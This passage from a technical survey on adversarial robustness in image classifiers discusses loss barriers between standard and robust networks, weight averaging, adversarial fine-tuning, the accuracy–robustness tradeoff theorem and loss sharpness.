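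| One network trained against ℓ∞ and ℓ2 | 81.61% | 48.57% | 45.92% | 35.64% | 34.37% |
| Best point on the ℓ∞–ℓ2 curve | 80.90% | 48.19% | 48.63% | 38.05% | 36.3% |
| One network trained against all three | 81.35% | 40.14% | 48.58% | 47.50% | 38.35% |
| Best point on the ℓ∞–ℓ1 curve | 82.66% | 46.54% | 48.76% | 47.06% | 41.94% |

The first row describes a network trained for 200 epochs, so it only approximates the ℓ∞ endpoint of the curves. Both papers plot the accuracies of the other endpoints but do not state the values. They also report that the ℓ∞-trained network classified 21.85% of images correctly under all three attacks, which is impossible if its accuracy under the ℓ1 attack alone was only 16.61%.

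Compared with the ℓ∞-trained network, the best point on the ℓ∞–ℓ2 curve gains 19 points of accuracy under ℓ2 attack and loses less than one point under ℓ∞ attack. Clean accuracy falls by about four points. But a single network trained against both attacks does nearly as well, so most of the gain evidently comes from training on both attacks rather than from anything particular to the region between the endpoints. The comparison also favours the curve a little, since neither paper mentions using separate images to choose the best point.

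As on a standard-robust path, it is harder to tell whether there is a barrier, because the ℓ∞-trained network already has a fairly high loss under ℓ2 attack, and Wang, Li and Liu don't report whether the loss rises above that starting value. Fitting for 100 or 150 epochs made the curve smoother than fitting for 50, so some of the bumps on the shorter run came from unfinished fitting. The best point was about equally robust in either case. Wang, Li and Liu also found points of high robustness on CIFAR-100 and with WideResNet-28-10, a shallower but much wider network.

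The networks on such a curve differ in which images they get wrong. When Wang, Li and Hero averaged the outputs of five networks from their ℓ∞–ℓ1 curve, accuracy under ℓ∞ PGD rose from 46.54% for the best single network to 55.46%. Under the stronger AutoAttack, it rose from 44.88% to 49.33%, so about half of the apparent gain under PGD was due to PGD being a weaker attack.

### Averaging the descendants of one robust network

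Croce, Rebuffi and colleagues (2023), in *Seasoning Model Soups for Robustness to Adversarial and Natural Distribution Shifts*, trained a network to resist attacks bounded in one norm, fine-tuned a copy to resist attacks bounded in another, and took weighted averages of the two networks' weights. These averages, called model soups, lie on a straight line, rather than a curve, between the original network (the parent) and the fine-tuned copy (the descendant). The parent's share of the average is $\alpha$, so $\alpha = 1$ gives the parent and $\alpha = 0$ gives the descendant.

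On CIFAR-10, they trained a WideResNet-28-10 from random weights for 200 epochs against each of the three norms, with budgets of 8/255 for ℓ∞, 128/255 for ℓ2 and 12 for ℓ1. The ℓ2 budget is half what Wang, Li and Liu used. They then fine-tuned each network towards each of the other norms for ten epochs. On ImageNet, they started from an ℓ∞-robust vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, and fine-tuned it for a third of an epoch, one epoch or three. The ImageNet budgets were 4/255 for ℓ∞, 4 for ℓ2 and 255 for ℓ1. They tested the soups with 40 steps of AutoPGD on all CIFAR-10 test images and 5,000 ImageNet images.

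Along the line from the ℓ∞-robust parent to its ℓ1-robust descendant, ℓ∞ accuracy gradually fell and ℓ1 accuracy gradually rose. When the norms were more similar (ℓ2 paired with ℓ∞ or ℓ1), some networks in the middle were more robust than the specialised networks at the ends. For the ℓ∞ parent and its ℓ2 descendant, the CIFAR-10 network most robust to ℓ∞ attack was at $\alpha = 0.9$, so a small step towards ℓ2 robustness also improved ℓ∞ robustness. On ImageNet, the best $\alpha$ was above 1, which is past the parent in the direction away from the descendant.

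Croce and colleagues also averaged three networks, varying the three averaging weights in steps of 0.2, and again found a smooth trade-off between the kinds of robustness. The best average for resisting all three attacks used only the ℓ∞ and ℓ1 networks. This fits the theorem above, because the ℓ2 budget of about 0.50 is below the 0.61 that resistance to the other two attacks would guarantee in a linear classifier.

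The best average classified 42.0% of test images correctly under all three attacks, compared with 47.2% for a network fine-tuned against all of them together. That fine-tuning took only ten epochs from a robust parent, so good networks for all three attacks exist near the parent. The averages don't reach them because every average of three networks lies in the plane through those three points, while a fitted curve can bend out of that plane.

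### The clean descendant

On ImageNet, Croce and colleagues also fine-tuned the ℓ∞-robust transformer on clean images and averaged the result with the original model. Changing the mixing weight smoothly traded clean accuracy against robust accuracy. They plot this trade-off without reporting numerical values, and they describe no dip in either accuracy between the two models.

A second experiment, meant mainly to adapt networks to unusual kinds of photograph, also measured clean accuracy after much longer fine-tuning. Croce and colleagues fine-tuned the robust transformer on clean images for 100 epochs, a third of the length of a full training run. They then searched for the weighted combination of this network, its robust parent and the ℓ1 and ℓ2 descendants that did best on average over ImageNet and seven related test sets. The best combination gave the clean descendant and the robust parent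 similar positive weights. It classified 82.49% of ordinary ImageNet images correctly, compared with 76.88% for the robust parent and 82.64% for a standard network trained separately.

A network well inside a region of high clean loss could not be that accurate. The winning network may not lie exactly on the line between the clean descendant and its parent, because two of its four ingredients were ℓ1 and ℓ2 descendants. Its accuracy is still good evidence that all these networks share a basin in clean loss, and so that such a basin can contain both a robust solution and one trained for clean accuracy.

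The evidence on robust loss is less clear. Robust accuracy falls along the line towards the clean descendant, as it must if the clean network is vulnerable. The decline is smooth, so it gives no sign of a hill in the loss. But the experiment measured accuracy, not loss, so a hill near the clean end could go unnoticed.

The clean descendant also isn't fully a standard network, because it began as a robust one and may have kept some of its parent's features and robustness. A standard network trained from random weights could lie in a different basin, and turning such a network into a robust one is harder. Croce and colleagues note that their short fine-tuning works poorly when it starts from a standard network.

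### Why descendants can be averaged

The experiments on different norms are not a controlled comparison because they leave some combinations untested, so they don't establish that separately trained networks need a curve while related ones need only a straight line. General experience does support that conclusion. Yao and colleagues observe that straight lines of low loss usually require either a shared early part of training or matched neurons.

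| Endpoints | Straight line | Curve fitted to clean images | Curve fitted to both attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained separately | Not reported | High clean accuracy, low robustness to both attacks (Wang, Li and Liu) | Contains networks robust to both (Wang, Li and Liu) |
| Parent and descendant | Gradual trade-off (Croce and colleagues) | Not reported | Contains networks robust to both (Wang, Li and Hero) |

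Wang, Li and Hero made their ℓ1 endpoint by training a copy of the ℓ∞ network for ten more epochs, which cut the total computing time by about 36%. They still joined the two networks with a fitted curve, and clean accuracy and clean loss stayed level along it. Croce and colleagues needed no curve for a similar pair, so the curve was probably unnecessary for avoiding a barrier, though it may have produced more robust networks in the middle.

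There is a simple reason why a short period of fine-tuning should leave no barrier under any norm. Write $z$ for the scores that the network gives to the classes before it converts them into probabilities. If the weights move only a little, the scores change almost linearly along the line between parent and descendant, for every altered image:

$$z(w(t); x+\delta) \approx (1-t)\,z(w_A; x+\delta) + t\,z(w_B; x+\delta)$$

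Cross-entropy is a convex function of the scores, so its value at a mixture of two sets of scores is at most the same mixture of their losses. If the relation above held exactly, then for every $\delta$

$$\ell(w(t); x+\delta, y) \le (1-t)\,\ell(w_A; x+\delta, y) + t\,\ell(w_B; x+\delta, y)$$

Each loss on the right is at most the loss under the strongest attack on that endpoint. The inequality therefore still holds when an attacker picks the worst $\delta$ for the network in the middle, and averaging over images gives

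$$L_{\text{robust}}(w(t)) \le (1-t)\,L_{\text{robust}}(w_A) + t\,L_{\text{robust}}(w_B)$$

This means that the barrier above the sloping baseline is zero. The argument doesn't depend on the norm or the budget, so it covers all three attacks and the clean loss, where the budget is zero. It also allows the robust loss to be lowest in the middle of the line or beyond one of its ends, as in the tests with ℓ2 descendants.

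The argument suits the short ImageNet fine-tuning, which lasted at most three epochs and used a tenth of the learning rate of full training. It is less convincing for CIFAR-10, where the fine-tuning learning rate peaked at 0.1, the initial rate for training from random weights. Ten epochs at that rate may carry the weights too far for the scores to change linearly, and so may the 100 epochs of clean fine-tuning on ImageNet. For these networks, the shared start probably matters mainly because it gives parent and descendant the same neuron order and many of the same features.

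Both explanations depend on the common parent, so neither predicts what happens between networks trained separately. The missing straight-line test would need to be run on such networks both with and without matching their neurons. If matching removed the barrier between an ℓ∞-robust and an ℓ2-robust network, the common parent would have been useful mainly for keeping the neurons aligned. If a barrier remained, the two kinds of training would seem to produce features that can't be combined by interpolating the weights.

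### Merging in newer defences

Recent work uses these connections to build defences and measures barriers only incidentally. A Chinese journal paper from 2025, *元微调对抗训练* ("meta fine-tuning adversarial training"), trains two branches. One starts from a robust network and improves its resistance to norm-limited attacks, while the other trains against composite attacks, which combine several kinds of change to an image. The method repeatedly merges the branches' weights during training, with periodic re-initialisation. Merging this often presumably keeps the branches close enough to average. Soups merged only once, at the end of training, have to keep fine-tuning short for the same reason.

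In *Robust CurveMoE*, Zhang and Wang (2026) joined an ℓ1-robust and an ℓ∞-robust WideResNet-28-10, each trained on CIFAR-100 for 150 epochs, with a curve fitted against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks. Under AutoAttack, ℓ1 and ℓ∞ accuracy were each generally higher near the endpoint trained for that norm. Accuracy under ℓ2 attack had two peaks, both away from the endpoints. No single point on the curve is therefore best against all three attacks.

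Zhang and Wang used this to build a network in which three layers exist in four versions, called experts, taken from different points on the curve. A small router chooses one version for each input, and all other layers are shared. An attacker can try to steer an image towards an expert that is weak against the attack in use. Zhang and Wang therefore considered only points whose lowest accuracy across the norms was within two percentage points of the best such value on the curve, which can exclude the specialised endpoints. The share of images the network classified correctly under all three attacks was 2.37 percentage points higher than the strongest earlier method's on CIFAR-100, and 2.13 points higher on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The network also received further adversarial training after assembly, so the gain isn't due to the curve alone.

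One way they reduced computation was to adjust only the 30% of the movable point $c$'s weights that had the largest gradients at the start and freeze the rest.

| Weights of $c$ adjusted | Clean | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 57.52% | 18.78% | 35.29% | 16.78% |
| 30%, largest gradients | 56.82% | 18.33% | 34.67% | 16.41% |
| 30%, chosen at random | 52.95% | 17.93% | 30.75% | 12.39% |

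With the well-chosen 30%, average accuracy fell by less than one point on every measure. Zhang and Wang don't state where $c$ started. If it started at the midpoint of the two endpoints, a common choice, the frozen 70% of the weights moved in a straight line between their values in the two networks, and bending the path in the remaining 30% was enough to make it almost as robust as a fully fitted curve.

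## Moving between standard and robust weights by further training

Adversarial fine-tuning continues training a standard network on adversarially perturbed images. Each step changes the weights a little, so the training run traces a path from standard to robust weights without fitting a curve or matching neurons. Training a robust network further on clean images gives a path in the other direction. Both kinds of run also provide evidence on whether a network must lose clean accuracy to become robust, as Zhao and colleagues inferred from their loss barrier.

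### From a standard network to a robust one

Jeddi, Shafiee and Wong (2020), in *A Simple Fine-tuning Is All You Need*, trained a WideResNet-28-10 on clean images for 200 epochs and then on adversarial images for only ten. In the second phase, the learning rate starts low, rises for a few epochs and then falls quickly. The low start protects what the network has learned about clean images, and the quick fall limits overfitting to the adversarial ones. For ImageNet, they fine-tuned a publicly available ResNet-50.

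| Images and attack budget | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 95.01% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Adversarial, from random weights | 87.25% | 45.84% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard, then ten adversarial epochs | 88.15% | 51.7% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Standard | 82% | 0% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Adversarial, from random weights | 62% | 20.50% |
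| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Standard, then ten adversarial epochs | 68.15% | 23.29% |
| ImageNet, 2/255 | Standard | 76.04% | 0.13% |
| ImageNet, 2/255 | Adversarial, from random weights | 68.0% | 45.0% |
| ImageNet, 2/255 | Standard, then ten adversarial epochs | 69.5% | 43.0% |

The network in the first two CIFAR-10 rows is slightly deeper than the one in the third. Even so, ten epochs are evidently enough to make a standard network about as robust as one trained adversarially from random weights.

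Suzuki, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Finetuning with Latent Representation Constraint to Mitigate Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff*, found similar results under the stronger AutoAttack. Twenty epochs of adversarial fine-tuning lowered a WideResNet-34-10's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 95.37% to 87.54% and raised its robust accuracy from 0% to 48.74%. Adversarial training from random weights gave 87.14% clean and 44.04% robust accuracy.

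The higher robust accuracy may come from the adversarial phase being short, since robust loss on test images often rises late in a long run. Jeddi and colleagues fine-tuned one standard network with six schedules that differed only in the number of epochs before each halving of the learning rate. As that number increased, the network became more robust on training images but did worse on both clean and attacked test images.

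These accuracies don't show whether the robust loss falls steadily along the way. The standard network already misclassifies nearly every attacked image, so its robust accuracy would stay near zero even if its robust loss rose at first.

The robust loss can generally be expected to fall along the path, because adversarial training moves the weights in the direction that lowers it. With a perfect attack, very small steps and the whole training set in every step, the robust training loss would never rise, so no point on the path would have a higher loss than the standard network. Real runs use larger steps and small batches, so the loss fluctuates, and an idealised run might also get stuck where a noisy one would not. Still, a high barrier seems unlikely on a path that training covers in ten epochs from a cautious start. Saving the weights every few batches and running a new attack on each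 saved network would show whether there is one.

A steady fall would contradict the more general statement by Zhao and colleagues that a barrier always separates robust from non-robust networks. It would still be consistent with their curves, which ended at a robust network trained separately.

A fine-tuned network seems to stay closer to its standard parent. Suzuki and colleagues compared the activations of robust and standard networks on clean images, just before the final pooling step. The cosine similarity was 0.255 when the robust network was trained from random weights and 0.753 when it was fine-tuned from the standard network. They attribute the low value to the difference between clean and attacked images, but part of it probably comes from neuron order. The measure compares neurons by position, and neuron order differs between separately trained networks. Two separately trained standard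 networks might therefore also have a low similarity.

The full method, ARREST, keeps the network close to its parent. It penalises differences between the fine-tuned network's signals for an attacked image and the parent's signals for the clean image. When the signals for a clean image drift too far, it also replaces the attack on that image with random noise. ARREST raised the similarity to 0.901, clean accuracy to 90.24% and robust accuracy to 50.20%. Using the clean image instead of the noisy one kept clean accuracy high, but robust accuracy then did not improve during fine-tuning.

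The standard phase can end before the network is fully trained. *Ignition Phase* (2025) replaces the first 20 of 100 adversarial epochs with standard ones. This clearly improved clean accuracy, kept robustness similar and cut training time by about 17%. An experiment in *Improving the affordability of robustness training for DNNs* (2020) suggests that robustness stays similar because early attacks don't teach the network much. A fully trained robust ResNet-50 classified adversarial images made using its own weights from the first epochs almost as accurately as clean images.

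*Feature Purification* (2020) also proves that the route works in a simplified theoretical setting. Clean training first brings the clean loss close to zero, and robust training then continues from those weights. For a suitable range of settings, the final network classifies 99.9% of examples correctly under an attack that reduces the clean-trained network's accuracy to 0.01%.

Starting adversarial training from standard weights does not always help. Shaeiri and colleagues found no benefit on MNIST at a large attack budget. In *Seasoning Model Soups for Robustness to Adversarial and Natural Distribution Shifts*, Croce and colleagues needed to start from a robust network because their fine-tuning was very short. Longer fine-tuning does not always solve the problem. *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single $l_p$-Threat Models* (2021) describes fine-tuning a ResNet-18 against ℓ∞,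 ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks together. When the starting network was standard, clean accuracy dropped sharply, and even after 15 epochs robustness remained lower than with a robust start. Resisting ℓ∞ attacks alone is easier, which may be why Jeddi and colleagues succeeded in ten epochs.

### From a robust network back towards a standard one

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Generalization of Adversarial Training via Robust Critical Fine-Tuning*, trained robust networks further on clean images, but changed only one layer. Their method, RiFT, looks for a layer that can change without much harm to robustness. For each layer $i$, with weights $w_i$, it estimates how much the robust loss can rise if that layer's weights move by up to a tenth of their length:

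$$C_i = \max_{\|\Delta_i\| \le 0.1\,\|w_i\|} L_{\text{robust}}(w+\Delta_i) - L_{\text{robust}}(w)$$

Here $\Delta_i$ is zero outside layer $i$. To save computation, Zhu and colleagues attack the training images once, using the original network, and keep those images fixed while they search for the most harmful $\Delta_i$ by gradient ascent.

The layers of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 differed in how much changing their weights could reduce robustness. In the least critical layer, the worst change raised the robust loss by 0.09 and lowered robust accuracy by 2.86 points. In one of the last layers, it raised the robust loss by 12.94 and lowered robust accuracy by 53.03 points, nearly all the robust accuracy the network had.

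RiFT then freezes everything except the least critical layer and trains that layer on clean images for ten epochs at a low learning rate. Finally, it moves along the straight line from the original weights to the fine-tuned ones,

$$w(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,w_{\text{robust}} + \alpha\,w_{\text{tuned}},$$

and picks the point with the highest clean accuracy among those whose robust accuracy is at most 0.1 points below the original. The chosen $\alpha$ usually lay between 0.6 and 0.9.

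Zhu and colleagues prove that the robust loss can't rise by more than $C_i$ while the layer stays within the 10% limit, which follows from the definition of $C_i$. This offers little protection in practice because the fixed images and the approximate search can make the measured $C_i$ too low, and RiFT doesn't enforce the limit during fine-tuning.

The table gives accuracies before and after RiFT. The attack is ten-step PGD with a budget of 8/255, and Tiny-ImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

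| Network | Measure | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Clean | 81.46% → 83.44% | 57.10% → 58.74% | 49.10% → 50.61% |
| ResNet-18 | Robust | 53.63% → 53.65% | 30.15% → 30.17% | 23.28% → 23.34% |
| ResNet-34 | Clean | 84.23% → 85.41% | 58.67% → 60.88% | 50.96% → 52.54% |
| ResNet-34 | Robust | 55.31% → 55.34% | 30.50% → 30.58% | 24.27% → 24.37% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | Clean | 87.41% → 87.89% | 62.35% → 64.56% | 52.78% → 55.31% |
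| WideResNet-34-10 | Robust | 55.40% → 55.41% | 31.66% → 31.64% | 26.07% → 26.17% |

Clean accuracy rose by 0.5 to 2.5 points, and accuracy on images with blur, noise and similar damage rose by 0.6 to 2.2 points. Robust accuracy barely changed, partly because the selection rule excludes any network that loses more than 0.1 points. Zhu and colleagues chose both the robust networks and their fine-tuned versions by accuracy on test images, which may inflate the results. They did not use AutoAttack for these measurements.

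In the ResNet-18 experiment, clean accuracy rose along the line, and robust accuracy also rose at first, by about 0.3 points. Moving a robust network's weights slightly towards clean training can therefore improve both accuracies. Zhu and colleagues argue from this that standard and robust networks need not rely on fundamentally different features.

The choice of layer matters less than one might expect from the large differences in $C_i$.

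| Layers of ResNet-18 trained on clean images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.46% | 53.63% |
| Least critical layer | 83.44% | 53.65% |
| Most critical layer | 83.36% | 52.48% |
| Last layer | 83.35% | 52.75% |
| All layers | 83.56% | 52.66% |
| Five least critical layers | 83.70% | 52.35% |

Training the whole network on clean images reduced robust accuracy by only about one point. The comparison also seems uneven, because the result for the least critical layer comes from the best point on the line, but all the alternatives below it lose more robustness than the selection rule allows, so their points must have been chosen differently. Stopping earlier on those lines might have preserved more robustness.

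There can be no barrier when only the last layer is trained. The earlier layers are frozen, so the class scores are a linear function of the weights that change. The convexity argument for averaging fine-tuned networks therefore holds exactly, however far those weights move, and neither the clean nor the robust loss can rise above the straight-line baseline.

RiFT recovers only a small part of the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, Zhu and colleagues started from a robust ResNet-18 that was about 13 points less accurate than Suzuki and colleagues' standard one, which reached 94.53%. RiFT gained two points. When the robust network came from one of four improved versions of adversarial training, RiFT gained 0.3 to 0.4 points for three of them and 1.45 points for the fourth.

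Longer clean training can close the gap completely. In *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (2019), networks train on attacked ImageNet images for 175 epochs, then on clean images for the rest of the run. An EfficientNet-B7, a large convolutional network, reached 84.8% clean accuracy this way, 0.3 points more than with clean training throughout. So robust training doesn't keep the weights in a region of poor clean accuracy. Such a network may also retain some robustness, as *Adversarial Robustness* (2020) reports for networks after adversarial pre-training and standard fine-tuning.

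### Replacing the layers of CLIP one at a time

Nobody seems to have tested RiFT on vision transformers or on CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions that classifies an image by finding the best-matching description. But Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes VLMs Robust?*, replaced the modules of a standard CLIP model with those of an adversarially fine-tuned copy, one at a time, starting at the input. The resulting hybrids are the corners of another path between standard and robust weights.

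Most of the robustness came from replacing the earliest layers. On Caltech256, a set of object photographs, replacing only the embedding layer, which first processes the image, raised robust accuracy from 0% to 55.0%. Also replacing the attention part of the first block raised it to 80.7%, and later replacements added little. On ImageNet, which had supplied the images for fine-tuning, the early replacements also lowered clean accuracy. On Flowers102, which the fine-tuning had not used, clean and robust accuracy both fell as more layers were replaced. CLIP may therefore lose some of its clean accuracy because of overfitting to ImageNet rather than because of robustness.

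The robust accuracies look too high, however. For FARE, the robust CLIP in this experiment, average accuracy over 16 datasets fell only from 54.5% to 53.7% when the PGD budget rose from 1/255 to 4/255. For another robust CLIP, accuracy under a different attack rose slightly when the budget doubled, which would not happen with a strong attack. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) reports that another adversarially fine-tuned CLIP has almost the same clean accuracy as FARE, 55.84%, but only 38.39% accuracy under attacks of 1/255. The models and test sets may differ, but the contrast suggests that Nie and colleagues' attacks were too weak. Stronger attacks might not change the order in which robustness appears, but they would probably lower the percentages.

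Interpolating the weights is a simpler way to move between the two kinds of CLIP. *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness* (2024) uses interpolation as a baseline for trading off clean and robust accuracy. A method that uses the original CLIP to guide fine-tuning did better on both.

### A tradeoff that no training can remove

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a classification problem in which high clean accuracy and high robust accuracy are incompatible for every classifier. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The input has one strong feature and $d$ weak ones:

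$$x_1 = \begin{cases} y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad\quad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y,\, 1)$$

The strong feature matches the label with probability $p$, say 0.95. Each weak feature is almost pure noise, but their average is very informative. With $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.03$, the average has mean $0.03y$ and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign gives the correct label 99.87% of the time.

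Now suppose an attacker may change every feature by $2\eta = 0.06$. This moves the mean of the weak features from $0.03y$ to $-0.03y$, and a classifier that uses only their average is right just 0.13% of the time. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so the attacker can't change its sign.

According to the theorem, any classifier with clean accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ satisfies

$$\text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

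against an attacker with a budget of at least $2\eta$.

The reason is that an attacked positive example with a correct strong feature looks exactly like a clean negative example with a wrong one. Let $a$ be the probability that the classifier answers "positive" when the strong feature is +1 and the weak features have the negative distribution. Let $b$ be the same probability when the strong feature is −1. On clean negative examples, the classifier's error rate is

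$$(1-p)\,a + p\,b.$$

On attacked positive examples, its accuracy is at most

$$p\,a + (1-p)\,b.$$

For $p \ge \tfrac12$, the second expression is at most $p/(1-p)$ times the first. The same argument works with the labels swapped, and averaging the two cases gives the theorem.

With $p = 0.95$, the factor is 19. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy has at most 76%. A classifier that relies only on the strong feature has 95% clean and robust accuracy. More data can't remove this limit, because the proof applies to any classifier, however it was found.

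### A tradeoff without a barrier

Linear classifiers show that this tradeoff doesn't need a loss barrier. Take a classifier with the score $w^\top x$ and the logistic loss, which is cross-entropy for two classes:

$$\ell(w; x, y) = \log\big(1+\exp(-y\,w^\top x)\big)$$

For a fixed input, attacked or not, this is a convex function of $w$. Taking the maximum over attacks and averaging over examples preserve convexity, as in the argument for fine-tuned networks. Neither the clean nor the robust loss therefore has a barrier on the straight line between any two weight settings. The theorem still applies, so every linear classifier for this problem must trade clean accuracy against robust accuracy.

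The table below shows what happens on the line between two classifiers, using the numbers above and an attack budget of 0.06. The weights are hand-picked to simplify the calculation, but convexity also rules out a barrier between trained classifiers.

| Weight on the strong feature | Total weight on the weak features | Clean loss | Robust loss | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
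| 0 | 100 | 0.075 | 3.08 | 99.87% | 0.13% |
| 1.5 | 50 | 0.088 | 0.89 | 97.5% | 40.7% |
| 3 | 0 | 0.199 | 0.22 | 95% | 95% |

At the midpoint, the clean loss is 0.088, below the endpoint average of 0.137, and the robust loss is 0.89, below its endpoint average of 1.65. The robust loss falls all the way from the first classifier to the last. Neither loss has a barrier, but clean accuracy falls as robust accuracy rises, and the theorem rules out any classifier with 99.87% clean and robust accuracy.

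Tsipras and colleagues prove that training leads to the two extremes for a related linear classifier, the support vector machine. When the weak features are slightly more informative than here, minimising the clean loss gives over 99% clean accuracy and under 1% robust accuracy, while minimising the robust loss gives clean and robust accuracy of $p$. They say the proof adapts easily to logistic regression.

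A barrier can exist without any tradeoff, as it can between a network and a copy with its neurons reordered. So the barrier that Zhao and colleagues found does not show that robustness requires a tradeoff.

### What a barrier might still indicate

The case for a connection between the barrier and the tradeoff is stronger in deep networks. A linear classifier can gradually reduce the weights on its weak features, but in a deep network the later layers depend on what the earlier layers extract. If standard and robust networks extract different features, a network halfway between them may have later layers that suit neither set. The need for different features would then cause both the barrier and the tradeoff. This explanation would be more convincing if the barrier remained after neuron matching.

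Wei, Zhao and Li (2023), in *Revisiting the Trade-off between Accuracy and Robustness via Weight Distribution of Filters*, offer some evidence that robust and standard networks differ in more than neuron order. They averaged the weights within each convolutional filter and plotted the distribution of these averages. In four architectures, including ResNet-18 and MobileNet-v2, the distribution was narrower for robust networks than for standard ones. Reordering the filters can't change this distribution. However, the narrower distribution may partly reflect smaller weights, because in a network with batch normalisation, filters can be scaled down without changing the outputs.

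Wei and colleagues conclude that one fixed set of weights can hardly be both accurate and robust, and they built a network that adjusts its weights to each input. They argue mathematically that adversarial training adds a penalty on the input gradient, which pushes the weights in a different direction from standard training. This explains why the weights differ, but it doesn't rule out a single set that is both accurate and robust.

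One can also treat the path experiments as a search for such a setting. Neither the fitted curves nor fine-tuning in either direction has produced a network with both high robustness and the clean accuracy of standard training. These failures are some evidence of a real tradeoff, although each method explores only a small part of weight space. This evidence comes from the accuracies of the networks found, so it would be just as strong if every path were free of barriers.

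Some of the networks in these experiments did not have the best available tradeoff between clean accuracy and robustness. RiFT improved clean accuracy without a measurable loss of robustness, and the midpoint of Tatro and colleagues' matched curve had better clean accuracy and robustness than the curve's robust endpoints. Jeddi and colleagues improved both on ImageNet by starting from a better standard network, which had been trained on about a billion additional images. After adversarial fine-tuning, it had 74.5% clean and 50.5% robust accuracy, compared with 69.5% and 43.0% when they started from the ordinary network.

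### The size of the gap on CIFAR-10

Suzuki and colleagues compared the leading methods of 2023 under AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255. AWP perturbs the weights as well as the inputs during adversarial training, LBGAT uses a standard network's outputs to guide the robust network, and RST adds extra training images.

| Method | Extra images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | No | 95.37% | 0% |
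| Adversarial training from random weights | No | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| AWP | No | 85.57% | 54.04% |
| LBGAT | No | 88.22% | 52.18% |
| ARREST | No | 90.24% | 50.20% |
| RST | Yes | 91.62% | 54.81% |
| ARREST with the RST images | Yes | 93.17% | 55.73% |

Without extra images, methods with higher clean accuracy tend to have lower robust accuracy. Plain adversarial training is an exception, with lower clean and robust accuracy than both LBGAT and ARREST. With extra images, ARREST comes within 2.2 points of standard training's clean accuracy, but it still misclassifies more than 40% of attacked images.

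Nie and colleagues' 2026 version of CLIP does much better on CIFAR-10, with 93.6% clean and 83.1% robust accuracy. But the attack budget was half as large, and the doubts about their attacks apply here too.

The amount of training data also affects the tradeoff. Tsipras and colleagues found that with few training examples, adversarial training can improve clean accuracy, especially on MNIST. The benefit shrank as they added data, and eventually adversarial training reduced clean accuracy.

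Their theorem can't by itself explain the low robust accuracies in the table. ARREST with extra images has a clean error of 6.83%. For the theorem to cap robust accuracy at 55.73% at that error, $p/(1-p)$ would have to be about 8.2, so $p$ would be about 0.89. But a classifier using only the strong feature would then have 89% accuracy on both clean and attacked inputs, which is far above any robust accuracy in the table. A two-class model is only a rough guide to a ten-class problem, but in that model most of the robust error would need another cause, such as too little data or imperfect training.

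## Whether robust minima are sharper than standard ones

The path experiments measure the loss between two networks, whereas sharpness is how fast the loss rises around a single network. Published results seem to conflict on whether robust networks have sharper minima than standard ones. Yao, Gholami and colleagues (2018), in *Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch Training and Robustness to Adversaries*, found that adversarial training led to flatter minima. Liu and colleagues found sharper minima at larger attack budgets, and Feng and Paudice found that sharpness rises early in adversarial training and then gradually falls.

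All three measured sharpness with respect to the weights. Adversarial training is meant to flatten the loss with respect to the input, which does not necessarily flatten it with respect to the weights. *Enhancing generalization in high energy physics using white-box adversarial attacks* (2024) compares training methods for a classifier of simulated particle collisions. Adversarial training flattened the loss with respect to the input, while methods that perturb the weights flattened it with respect to the weights. The two kinds of sharpness showed no visible correlation.

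### A few adversarial epochs after standard training

Yao and colleagues mainly studied batch size, the number of images per training step, but one of their experiments concerns adversarial training. They trained a LeNet on clean MNIST images and a small convolutional network on clean CIFAR-10 images for 100 epochs, then continued on attacked images for five epochs on MNIST and ten on CIFAR-10. They repeated this second phase with each of five attacks, including FGSM, a ten-step version of it and two attacks that also use the input Hessian. The attacks with a per-pixel limit could change each pixel by at most 0.1 on MNIST and 0.02 (about 5/255) on CIFAR-10.

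With each attack, the 20 largest eigenvalues of the weight Hessian were noticeably smaller after the adversarial phase than before it. On CIFAR-10, training with FGSM lowered clean accuracy from 79.46% to 71.82% and raised accuracy on FGSM images from 15.25% to 63.05%. But those images were made to fool the original network, so the 63.05% figure overstates the new network's robustness.

It is also unclear which loss surface became flatter. Yao and colleagues computed some of the MNIST eigenvalues from a single clean training image and don't state whether the larger samples were clean or attacked. If the larger samples were also clean, the experiment shows that the clean loss is flatter around a robust network, but the robust loss could still be sharper.

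The learning rate may have contributed to the flattening. It halved every five epochs in the clean phase, falling from 0.01 to about 0.00000002, then restarted at 0.01 for the adversarial phase. A high learning rate tends to keep training out of narrow valleys, so a few more epochs on clean images at 0.01 might also have flattened the network. Yao and colleagues describe no such control. But they also tracked the largest eigenvalue through training at several batch sizes, and it stayed lower with adversarial training, so the restart is unlikely to be the full explanation.

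### Sharpness over a whole training run

The step size $\eta$ limits how sharp a valley gradient descent can settle in. In a valley with curvature $\lambda$, each step multiplies the distance from the bottom by $1-\eta\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is greater than $2/\eta$, this factor is below −1, so every step overshoots and lands farther from the bottom on the other side. When standard training uses all the training images in every step, sharpness typically rises to about $2/\eta$ and then oscillates around it, a pattern known as the edge of stability.

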